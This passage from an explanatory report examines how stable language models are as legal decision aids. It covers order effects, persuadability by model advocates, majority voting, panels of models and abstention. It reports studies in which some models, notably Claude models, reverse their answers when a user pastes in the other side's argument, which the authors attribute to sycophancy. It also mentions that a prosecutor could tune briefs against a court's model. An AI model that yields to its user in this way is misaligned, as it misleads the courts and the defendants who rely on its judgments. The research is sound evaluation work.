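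In the asylum case, where the question was whether the person had applied in time, stories of torture and persecution produced no drift in any model. The largest effect for a single case was +2.1 points, on the residence requirement, and the largest for a single model was +6.1 points, in the small Llama-3-8B. The researchers excluded rules with waivers, where hardship might legitimately change the answer. Immigration officials and judges have to apply such rules, and an emotional story is most likely to cause trouble there, because part of it may be legally relevant and part may not.

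### Why the results disagree

Hu and colleagues found pervasive bias and Chun and Elkins found almost none. Their experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Task | Form of the answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chun and Elkins | Apply a stated rule, often a number | One of two decisions | An emotional story |
| Hu and colleagues | Sentence an offender | Months in prison | One detail about the people, the crime or the court |
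| Liu | Assess damages, sentences or character | An amount or a rating | Prestige or victimhood |
| Purushothama and colleagues | Interpret a disputed word | Covered or not covered | The format of the question |

The age and size of the models probably explain little. Hu and colleagues found no improvement in newer or larger models, and Chun and Elkins found no clear difference between leading commercial models and openly available ones. The amount of text changed explains even less, since naming a different court is a smaller edit than adding a story of persecution.

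#### Clear cases hide small influences

Under a rule such as "at least 680", nearly every case is far from the point where the decision would change. As with the order of the evidence, an influence that noticeably affects a close case may barely affect a clear one, so an experiment on clear cases could easily miss it.

The nine main cases look clear in this sense. Three of them call for approval (or, in the emergency department, priority), and the models' overall approval rate in one version of the experiment was 33.8%, almost exactly what perfect decisions would give. Chun and Elkins also tried three ambiguous cases. Across these, the average drift was +2.3 points (interval −2.7 to +7.1). In the case about whether a student had made "substantial progress", it was +8.2 (interval −1.5 to +17.9). That interval is compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

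They reply, fairly, that most institutional decisions are clear-cut. Their results are encouraging for a court clerk checking whether an appeal arrived within the deadline. But people rarely need a second opinion on simple numerical comparisons, such as whether 672 is less than 680.

#### Some irrelevant facts are good predictors

Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to contain no information about the right decision, but the details in the Chinese cases often do contain some, at least statistically. A model that has learned from thousands of judgments could use the court's level or the defendant's wealth or registration to predict the sentence a human judge would give, even where the law forbids the court to consider such facts.

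This could also explain why sympathy for the defendant did not affect GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave it. The case file set out a legal question and a precedent, and the defendant's character did not help to answer it. If this explanation is right, courts should worry most about legally irrelevant facts that correlate with harsher or more lenient treatment in real cases. These facts may look dull, and the name of the court is more likely to be one of them than a tearful letter is.

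#### The form of the answer and the way of scoring it

Hu and colleagues' measure counts a change from 36 months to 38, but an experiment with only two possible decisions can't register so small a change. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the average drift, whereas a count of changed answers includes them all. So the same behavior could score well on Chun and Elkins' main measure and badly on Hu and colleagues'.

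The form of the answer may reverse how models compare with people. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, the models rated guilt higher than people did but convicted less often. A tester should therefore ask for the kind of answer the court would use.

#### When the rules run out

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares tasks with and without a prescribed answer, although the task was marking exams. Three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Humans and models agreed when the marking rules settled both parts of the grade, but the examiners split between two coherent readings when the rules left a question of interpretation open.

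Twenty-two of the 26 models gave grades in or near the range of the majority reading, and none consistently followed the minority one. When the rules leave a question open, models may still settle on the same reading. A court that consulted several models would then see them agree without learning that a trained examiner had read the rules differently.

Some questions in criminal files can be answered by looking something up, and others can't. Someone can check whether the powder that police found on Mateusz S. was on the list of controlled substances, and an emotional letter from his mother would probably not change a model's answer. But no one can look up whether Krzysztof B. or his friend was driving the car that ended up in the ditch. Testers need cases like Krzysztof's to find out whether a model would be swayed by someone's job or home town, or by how a prosecutor words the question.

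## Changing the advocate

The verdict should stay the same when a file is rearranged, because the new order gives nobody a new reason to convict or acquit. A lawyer's argument can supply a reason even if it adds no evidence. Suppose the judge in Krzysztof B.'s drunk-driving case skims past the builder's account of seeing the friend take the wheel. If defence counsel then points out that the builder supports the friend's story, the judge should be more inclined to acquit.

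The law requires judges to listen in this way, under the principle *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). A judge who lets both sides speak after making up her mind has not followed it. The opposite fault is to side with whoever argues better, so that the same defendant goes to prison with one lawyer and goes free with another. The legal philosopher Amalia Amaya calls these faults "rigidity and stubbornness" and "floppiness and fleetingness". A test that varies the arguments therefore has no obvious correct result, unlike a test that varies the order of the evidence, where the judgment should not change at all.

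### Models arguing before models

In *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) ran the first systematic test of this kind on legal questions. They had language models argue real appeals before other language models, using 15 appeals that had divided the judges. Five came from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's American collection, and the other ten were the five most recent split decisions from each of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and the Irish Supreme Court.

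GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Pilot tests had suggested that some were more persuasive than others. Each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case, using only the facts and the legal question. Each then wrote five more per side, using a summary of the real lawyers' arguments as well.

Ten models or pairs of closely related models served as judges, each in one version with more reasoning and one with less, for a total of 20 set-ups. In every trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The advocates were assigned to sides at random. The judge had to reason step by step and decide as a court in the relevant country would. Each set-up decided 1,200 trials.

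### Measuring persuadability

If a judge ignored the arguments, every advocate would win about half its trials, because it would represent the stronger side as often as the weaker one. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from half. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, pairwise persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a p₂ of (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 0.5.

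The score for a whole group of advocates is the sum of the differences in wins for each pair, divided by twice the total number of trials. Suppose three advocates meet in 100 trials per pair, with results of 75–25, 60–40 and 50–50. The score is (50 + 20 + 0)/600, or about 0.117, so the stronger advocate wins about 62% of the time on average.

The score also shows what a change of lawyer would do to a litigant. Let a be a party's chance of winning with the stronger advocate, and b its chance after the two advocates swap sides. The stronger advocate's win rate w is the average of a and 1 − b, so

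a − b = 2w − 1 = 2p₂

If one advocate wins 75% of the time against another, swapping them lowers the chance of winning for the party the stronger advocate first represented by 50 percentage points on average, even though the facts and the law are the same.

Low scores are slightly inflated. The formula counts whichever advocate won more often as the stronger one, so chance can only raise the score. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge unaffected by the arguments would still score around 0.04.

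### Results by model

The ranges below cover both reasoning settings and both kinds of argument. The most lopsided pairing was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most lopsided pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60–63% | 73–79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60–62% | 66–73% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60–62% | 68–73% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–70% | 83–91% |
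| Qwen3-32B | 64–70% | 75–82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63–67% | 76–84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63–70% | 77–85% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 58–64% | 63–72% |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 60–62% | 68–73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62–63% | 71–78% |

All 20 set-ups favoured some advocates by more than chance would explain. But the judges all received the same random draw of cases and arguments, so the 20 results are not independent.

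Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* reported that stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more extreme contests. The paper's text also gives the 71% figure, but the highest score in its results is 0.2008, which is equivalent to 70%. The 90% comes from one set-up, which used DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Across all the set-ups, the stronger advocate in the most lopsided pairing won about 76% of cases on average. Legal Futures also described the advocates as prosecution and defence, but the experiment used opposing parties in appeals, which mostly concern points of law.

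### A low score can come from guessing

GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score. A low score could come from a judge that reasons independently, or from one that can't tell a good argument from a bad one and picks a winner more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran further tests to distinguish between these explanations in an extended version of the paper.

In one, they took trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In another, they asked each judge model to decide from the facts alone, then showed it an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected. Sometimes the argument came in a fresh run, and sometimes as a reply in a conversation that still contained the model's first answer. The table shows how often the decision changed. (Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro by then, so its successor took its place.)

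| Judge model | Order reversed | Other side's argument, fresh run | Other side's argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16–18% | 11–18% | 55–66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 14–17% | 17–19% | 6–11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 16–24% | 74–76% | 46–59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20–26% | 81–93% | 65–69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22–23% | 29–44% | 75–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26–27% | 77–82% | 63–85% |
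| GPT-5 Nano | 31–58% | 70–82% | 53–77% |
| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 35–38% | 75–86% | 90–92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28–31% | 72–81% | 78–84% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 Nano changed its decision in 58% of trials when the order of the arguments was reversed, compared with about 50% for a coin flip. When it received only the other side's argument, it changed its decision 82% of the time. GPT-5 Nano had looked like the least persuadable judge, but it was close to guessing when it had two arguments to compare.

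By contrast, the leading commercial models (the first three rows) rarely gave way to a one-sided argument in a fresh run, and they clearly favored one party in 73% to 87% of the cases, whichever advocates appeared. Their low scores probably reflect an assessment of the case, though the better advocate still shifted it.

#### Is the order effect real?

Seven of the 20 set-ups significantly favoured one position. DeepSeek's reasoning model and one Qwen3-8B set-up chose the party presented first more often. Mistral, Magistral, both Claude Haiku set-ups and one Qwen3-32B set-up chose the second more often. With Mistral, the second party won 65% of the time. The test reversed the order of the parties' names and arguments together, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

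Most of the changed decisions did not follow such a fixed preference, and some must be due to random variation. Suttle and Lillis compare the changes with how consistently each model answered without arguments, and conclude that order had an additional effect in almost every case. That is too confident for some of the models. Without arguments, GPT-5.1 with low reasoning gave its usual answer 89% of the time. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree between 11% and 20% of the time, depending on how the unusual answers were spread across the cases. Reversing the order changed 14% of decisions, so random variation alone could explain the changes. It could also explain them in both Gemini 3.1 Pro set-ups and two others.

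The effect looks real for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 16% to 18% of its decisions, whereas identical runs would have disagreed at most 10% of the time. This comparison is imperfect, because two good arguments may make a case closer than the bare facts do. Repeating the same prompt with the arguments in the same order would be a better control.

#### Hearing only one side

The Claude models were far more likely to change their answers when the argument came as a reply. Suppose a judge asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to suppress a gun, gets the answer "no", and pastes in the defence's argument. At these rates, the model would switch more than half the time. If she had included the same argument in her first question, it would still have answered "no" more than four times out of five. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The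 difference also violates procedural invariance, in the opposite direction from anchoring.

The fresh-run figures are more worrying for prosecutors, because a charging decision often comes before anyone has spoken for the suspect. A police summary that argues for a charge would be the only argument the model received. The openly available models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral reversed their judgments in 72% to 93% of these runs. Courts and prosecutors have good reason to choose such models, because they can run them on their own computers and keep case files private. However, GPT-5.1 wrote the arguments in these runs to win, so an ordinary police report might have less effect.

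In criminal cases, the effect appears smaller, at least for defendants' own statements. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Cho-Ying Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views in 500 invented cases. Adding a statement from the defendant left between 68% and 86% of the verdicts unchanged, and for 15 of the models it made the average verdict harsher. One explanation is that these statements concede facts as well as asking for sympathy. In one case, a woman accused of stabbing her partner says she reacted when he came at her with a bottle, which supports self-defence but also admits the stabbing. Random variation will again account for some of the changed verdicts.

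### Better points or better prose?

A judge who follows the better advocate is much easier to defend if that advocate found a legal point the other missed. If both made the same points and one merely wrote better, the judge has responded to style.

Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of good legal points by having an advocate model argue against itself, with only one side receiving the summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won more often in all eight contests, but usually by a small margin. With the summary, GPT-4o won 56% to 68% of trials, depending on the judge, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. Good legal points therefore help, and they seem to help a weaker advocate more. But giving every advocate the summary did not significantly reduce any judge's persuadability, so a lack of good points can't be the main reason GPT-4o lost.

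The models were generally more persuadable in the American cases than in the Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis see this as weak evidence that substance matters, since the models presumably know more American law and can argue it better. But there were only five cases from each country, so the American cases may have been closer.

The judges also differed in the style of advocacy they favoured. The Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more separate arguments, by up to 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Padding a brief with two extra points would therefore help or hurt depending on which model was judging, and neither preference has much to do with the merits.

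Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and picked the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. The models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices are an unreliable standard for evaluating the models.

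A preference for familiar prose could be part of the explanation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model that acted as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models also favour others from the same family. Three of Suttle and Lillis's four advocates also served as judges, so this preference could have inflated some scores, but it can't explain why models from other companies also preferred GPT-5.1.

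These tests also don't show whether persuasion improved the decisions. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers limited evidence from 30 Chinese civil cases. Strengthening the model that played the plaintiff brought the simulated judgments closer to the real ones, raising the score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant's model lowered it to 4.91. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a stronger plaintiff helps the judge by setting out the claims more clearly. The sample is small, and another language model assigned the scores, but it is plausible that good advocacy improves some decisions and distorts others.

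### How persuadable are human judges?

Nobody knows how human judges would score on the same measure. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, acknowledges this and says that finding out would require experiments on judges. Such an experiment looks feasible. To distinguish a human win rate of 60% from a model's 70%, researchers would need roughly 350 decisions from each, or about 24 judges deciding all 15 cases. (Judges whose decisions followed a personal pattern would push that number up.)

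Existing research shows that lawyers matter. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) used the grades that Justice Blackmun gave to lawyers' oral arguments and found that justices tended to vote for the side with the better grade. But a lawyer with a strong case finds it easier to sound good, and the researchers admitted that this could explain part of the result (quoted in The Monkey Cage, *more on the persuasiveness of oral arguments*, 2012).

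Random assignment avoids that problem. In Philadelphia, one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer was randomly assigned a public defender, and the rest got court-appointed private lawyers. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) found that public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19% and the probability of a life sentence by 62%. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov) compared co-defendants in the same San Francisco cases and found that public defenders reduced the probability of a prison sentence by 22%.

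These effects are large, so a model that responds to the advocate is not obviously worse than the present system. But a defence lawyer also finds witnesses, challenges evidence and negotiates pleas, all of which can change the case file. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, the advocates could change only 300 words of argument.

Without a human score, it is hard to say how much persuadability is too much. Suttle told Legal Futures that it was undesirable for the quality of the advocate to affect the outcome to this extent. The paper more cautiously calls the acceptable amount a political question that depends partly on how a justice system should treat people who argue less well. The experiment can't settle the question for criminal trials, because its short summaries mostly took the facts as given. A model might respond more or less strongly to a lawyer who attacks a witness's honesty than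 to one who interprets a statute.

### When one side has the better advocate

For the three leading commercial models, a win rate of 60% to 63% means that swapping the advocates would change a party's chance of winning by about 19 to 26 percentage points. If the same effect held for findings of guilt, the verdict in a close case could depend on who wrote the defendant's brief.

Poor defendants are the most exposed to weak advocacy. In *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017) found that court-assigned lawyers in Texas generally got worse results than privately hired ones. Part of the gap arose because the two groups handled different cases, and part because the same lawyer got different results when assigned than when hired. An able lawyer may therefore submit a weaker argument for a client who can't pay. That argument would hurt the defendant twice if it persuaded the judge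 less and also made the model she consults less likely to answer in the defendant's favor.

Language models could narrow this gap if prosecutors and public defenders both kept theirs up to date. The advocates in the experiment were ordinary commercial products, and a public defender could draft with GPT-5.1 as easily as a prosecutor. But the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, an older and a newer model from the same company, was enough to produce most of the lopsided results. A defence office that had not upgraded its software could lose cases for that reason.

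Access to the court's model would be a further advantage. A prosecutor who knew which model the judge used could draft twenty versions of a brief, test each one repeatedly on that model against the likely defence argument, and file the version that won most often. A public defender with a hundred open cases would rarely have time to do the same.

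## Ways to reduce instability

A court can submit the same case to a model many times with small changes, either to get a more stable answer or to find out that the model doesn't give a stable one. A prosecutor could use the same method to find the version of a brief that gets the answer she wants from the judge's model. Other ways to reduce instability involve changing the model, the question, or how the answer is presented to the judge.

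| Remedy | Condition it can serve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings and model version | Run consistency | The provider may withdraw the version |
| Majority vote over repeated runs | Run consistency | More runs |
| Averaging over orders | Order invariance | Many more runs |
| Written reasoning | None reliably | Slower answers, and early opinions in the context |
| Separate scores and a fixed rule | Order and procedural invariance | Connections between items are lost unless someone adds them |
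| Panel of different models | None, though disagreement is a warning | Several models to run and test |
| Consistency training | Order invariance | Access to the model's inner workings, and sometimes accuracy |
| Withholding an answer | None, but it keeps some unstable answers from the judge | No help with the hardest cases |

### Fixed settings and a fixed version

The easiest step is to set the temperature to 0, fix the random seed and request an exact release of the model instead of the latest one. This reduces random variation, although rounding on the provider's servers still causes some. It does not reduce a preference for later evidence, which in GPT-4o was practically unchanged at a low temperature.

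Turning off sampling can also make answers worse. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared models' ratings with human ones and found a trade-off between a model's consistency with itself and its performance.

A court may lose little by staying with an old version of a model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four successive releases of the MiniMax model as evaluators, mostly by having them pick the better of two answers. No release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. Swapping the order of the two answers changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of a release's verdicts, with the newest release at 14.7%. A court that accepts every upgrade may therefore have to repeat its tests for little benefit.

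### Repeated runs and a majority vote

Taking a majority vote over many runs mostly cancels out the random variation between them. Suppose a model gives the right verdict on a file in 70% of runs. The majority of 11 runs is then right about 92% of the time. Two clerks who each ask once will get different verdicts 42% of the time, but only 14% if each takes the majority of 11 runs.

If the model gives the wrong verdict in 70% of runs, a majority vote across runs is wrong 92% of the time. Voting can therefore make a bias that all the runs share, such as a preference for the evidence presented last, look like a settled conclusion. The 2026 paper *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* cites a finding by Bahuguna that voting can backfire on hard questions.

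Experiments with evaluators show that combining repeated runs can improve accuracy, but sometimes only slightly. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority of three runs was more accurate than a single run was on average, and for two models it was more accurate than the best of the three. But when Yang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy was 46.3% with one run per question, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The gain was small because the runs tended to be wrong on the same questions.

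Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the value of votes that share errors. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, n votes are worth

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.7 for repeated runs of the MiniMax models. At that value, five runs are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and a hundred runs to 1.4. The extra 95 runs would make the result more repeatable but hardly more likely to be right.

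Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that no amount of extra data removes a systematic bias, and that evaluators should estimate it and correct for it. A court could measure how far a model's guilt ratings rise when the incriminating evidence comes last, then subtract that amount. But people's ratings shifted by very different amounts across the six Polish cases. If a model's shifts also vary from case to case, a single correction would improve the ratings in some cases and worsen them in others.

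### Averaging over several orders

If the order of the evidence affects the answer, the software can submit the file in several orders and average the results. Take GPT-4o's average ratings without an interim question as if they came from one file. The model rates guilt at 3.54 when the exonerating half comes last and 4.77 when the incriminating half does:

average = (3.54 + 4.77) / 2 ≈ 4.16

gap = 4.77 − 3.54 = 1.23

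A prosecutor who sees only the average, 4.16, can't tell whether the model gave that rating in both orders or gave two ratings more than a point apart. If her threshold for charging were 4, the average would lead to a charge even though one of those two ratings would not, so she needs to see the gap as well. The average isn't necessarily more accurate than either rating, since the model may have interpreted the file correctly in one order and mixed up the dates in the other.

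#### Why it works, and why it is expensive

Let r(o) be the model's long-run average rating in order o. For a file with n items, the average over every possible order is

R = (1 / n!) × Σ_o r(o)

If a clerk rearranges the file before submitting it, the software still generates every possible ordering of its contents. It adds the same ratings in a different sequence, so R can't change. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) credits the general result to Murphy and colleagues (2019). The proof works for any model, including one that rates every defendant two points too high.

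Two items can be arranged in two orders, five in 120 and ten in 3,628,800. Running every order of a ten-item file one after another, at ten seconds a run, would take 420 days. Software therefore has to sample the orders, which makes the guarantee approximate. If ratings vary between orders with a standard deviation of one point, the average rating across 16 random orders has a standard deviation of a quarter of a point.

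A method that takes less computation is to move the first item to the end repeatedly, so that ten items need only ten orders and each item occupies every position once. *Hearing the Order* (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about audio. Voting over these rotations gave better results than the original order alone, and voting over every order did better still. But rotation mostly keeps the same neighbours together. The rotations of A, B, C never include A, C, B, so a clerk who starts from a different arrangement can still get a different answer.

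Sorting the documents by date before every run would be easy. Two clerks with the same dated documents would submit the same text, whatever order they had scanned them in. The model could still give too much weight to the most recent document, which might systematically favour one side.

#### Evidence from models that act as evaluators

Most recent experiments on order ask a model which of two answers is better, then swap the answers and ask again. A model that picks the same position both times has changed its verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judgments on 1,120 pairs were inconsistent in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older, smaller Llama3-8B.

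Models can strongly prefer one position over the other. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries of the same text in both orders. When Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position both times, it picked the second 794 times and the first once. GPT-4o-mini picked the second 273 times out of 300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 68 times out of 106.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the comparison in both orders, accept the verdict if it stays the same and record a tie if it changes. This requires one extra run. A court could do the same with the two sides' arguments, since Suttle and Lillis found that reversing their order often changed which party won.

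It is less clear whether averaging a model's judgments over different orders works for evidence. Two competing summaries make sense in either order, but a witness's withdrawal of an accusation makes little sense before the accusation itself. Shuffling a file could therefore add confusion as well as remove bias. No published experiment appears to have averaged a model's judgments over many orders of a criminal file and checked whether they improved.

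The closest test, reported in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), used 3,059 factual questions, each with between 3 and 60 passages of evidence. Averaging over a sample of passage orders improved the probabilities that two models gave, but about ten times as much for one model as for the other. In a separate test of 1,200 multiple-choice questions, averaging over 16 shuffles of the worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Averaging over orders may therefore give a court a steadier answer without making it noticeably better.

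#### What shuffling the evidence does not fix

The order of other parts of the prompt can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that evaluators' scores depended on the order of the score options and of the criteria. A charging tool that lists the elements of an offence might have the same problem, even if it repeatedly shuffles the evidence.

A prosecutor who wants recommendations on ten police reports would be safer submitting each report separately than uploading them all in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (2026) compared models' verdicts on items graded in batches with their verdicts on the same items alone. With a single order of each batch, between 11.2% and 19.7% of verdicts differed. Taking the majority verdict over nine orders only reduced this to between 9.1% and 18.6%, because the other items in the prompt stayed the same.

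Order-averaging also leaves the effect of an interim opinion in place, because GPT-4o's final rating rose after an interim question in both orders.

### Asking for written reasoning

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends requiring a detailed rationale before the verdict to reduce position bias. If a laboratory report overrides a roadside test, for example, a model that writes out its reasoning first might give the laboratory report precedence wherever each appears in the file.

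The legal evidence on whether written reasoning reduces instability is thin and not very encouraging. GPT-4o was often unstable on the split appeals even though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told it to think step by step. Bessis and colleagues did not test written reasoning because their prompts allowed only a rating.

Written reasoning can also introduce order effects. If a model reads a confession and writes "this strongly suggests guilt" before it considers a laboratory report, that interim opinion stays in the context and can influence the conclusion. The prompt could ask the model to list the facts with their dates first and give a conclusion only at the end, but it is unknown whether this would reduce order effects.

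### Scoring each item separately

A court could ask the model about one item of evidence at a time, rather than the whole file, and use ordinary software for the arithmetic. In the burglary case, one run would estimate the likelihood ratio for the neighbour's identification and a separate run the ratio for the phone record. The software would then multiply the prior odds by both ratios.

This method has order invariance because the model scores each item without the other in its context, and 12 × 1/3 equals 1/3 × 12. It also has procedural invariance because nobody asks the model for a verdict. The court can exclude an inadmissible item just by leaving out its score.

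Separate scores can mislead when pieces of evidence are connected, as they often are. In the example of the carpet fibres and the earlier visit to the house, separate scores would put the odds of guilt at 6:1 instead of 1:1. *The Problem of Civil and Criminal Identification* (2025) notes that DNA analysts can multiply the probabilities for separate genetic markers because they assume that the markers are independent. That assumption would not hold for two witnesses who discussed the burglary before talking to the police.

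A Bayesian network can represent these connections in a diagram, with arrows showing which facts affect the probability of which others. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) uses one to show how each new item of evidence changes the case against a defendant. But someone has to draw the arrows and supply the probabilities. If a language model did this after reading the whole file, the order of the material in the file could affect the diagram.

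The scores may also be poor. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), even the way forensic experts should estimate a likelihood ratio is controversial. Small errors in the same direction multiply. If a model sets the likelihood ratio 20% too high for each of ten items of evidence, the final odds are about six times too high.

A fixed rule also gives weight to evidence that many people think a court should not use. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) discusses a Minneapolis drug case in which someone sent a package of drugs to the address of two Hmong brothers. Based on the statistics in that case, combining the evidence of the package with the brothers' ethnicity would raise the probability of guilt above 90%. Nothing in the formula excludes ethnicity, so a person has to decide which evidence goes into it.

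No published experiment appears to have tested separate scoring by a language model on criminal files. Such an experiment would show how much accuracy a court gives up to guarantee order invariance.

### Panels of different models

A panel of models should do better than repeated runs of one model if models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

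The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. With nine voters, the formula gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

so the nine models were worth about two independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The shortage of independent votes persisted when Kohli changed the prompt or had the models reason step by step.

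Judging whether one sentence follows from another is much simpler than judging a criminal file, but there are signs of the same problem in law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that any two of their three main models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, while each agreed with the court on only 46% to 54%. They suggest that similar training could explain this, or that the short summaries tilted each case toward one side.

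Some researchers change how they combine the votes of several models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives less weight to agreement among models whose errors tend to coincide, and uses a small set of trusted examples to choose between voting methods. A court could assemble such a set for deadlines or statutory definitions, but could hardly do so for guilt in disputed cases, where nobody knows the right answers.

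Another option is to let a minority block the majority. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that evaluators tend to accept invalid answers and that a majority vote doesn't correct this. A minority veto helped, but not enough. Prosecutors might still find a veto useful. If three models recommend a charge and a fourth cites a laboratory finding of no controlled substance, the prosecutor should read the fourth model's response before counting votes.

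A panel of models also has to see the file in more than one order. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both gave more weight to later evidence, so if they agreed after reading the file in the same order, their agreement would partly reflect that shared bias. Giving each model the file in several orders would reduce this effect but require more runs.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also change the model itself, most simply by training it on the same questions in many different orders. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) explains that this may work less well than hoped because the training rewards the right answer in each order separately and doesn't explicitly penalize the model for changing its answer when the order changes. It can also reduce the model's general accuracy.

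Newer methods reward consistency directly. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) selected training questions on which a model had changed its answer when the options were reordered. It then tested the trained models on both orders of each pair of answers and all 24 orders of each four-option question. The reward must also include correctness, because a model could be perfectly consistent by always answering "guilty".

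A more radical approach gives all the options the same position number and prevents the model from relating one option to another while it reads them. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* reports that a design of this kind stopped Von 1.2, a model built for making decisions, from changing any of its answers in a test that reordered the options. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that modifying a model in this way can reduce its accuracy, and uses further training to recover it.

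These methods suit a list of options better than a case file. A model can assess four possible answers separately, but a withdrawal by Jakub P.'s accuser makes sense only if the model has also read the accusation. A model that could not relate the two statements would have the same weakness as separate scoring. Only courts that control their own model, perhaps including those in Shenzhen, could try such training. A court that rents a commercial model depends on the provider to do it.

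### Withholding an answer

When repeating a run or reordering the input changes the conclusion, the tool can decline to make a recommendation. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure it by coverage, the share of questions the tool answers, and by accuracy on those questions.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of withholding uncertain answers to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the penalty for an error against the penalty for giving no answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a withheld answer, the system should answer only when the probability of an error is below c. A prosecutor who thinks a wrong recommendation is five times as bad as none would set c at 0.2.

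The probability of an error is hard to know, and how well agreement indicates it depends on the task. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models answered 95.6% of one set of mathematics problems correctly. Answering only when all four agreed limited them to 85% of the problems but raised their accuracy to 99.5%. On a set of difficult science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time, because the models made the same mistakes. Disputed criminal cases are probably more like the science questions, and Claude 3.5's unanimous answers on the split appeals often disagreed with the court.

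Software outside the model should decide when to withhold an answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger and more accurate models were not reliably better at recognising questions they should not answer. Training models to abstain may not solve this, since *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent benefit of such training to better answers rather than to better decisions about when to abstain.

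*Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested an outside check on tax questions. While one run answered the question, another checked the question for contradictions and blocked the answer if it found one. This restored 70% to 83% of the abstentions but lowered accuracy on sound questions by up to 5.1 percentage points. However, the check looks for faults in the question, and a criminal file is not faulty just because two honest witnesses conflict.

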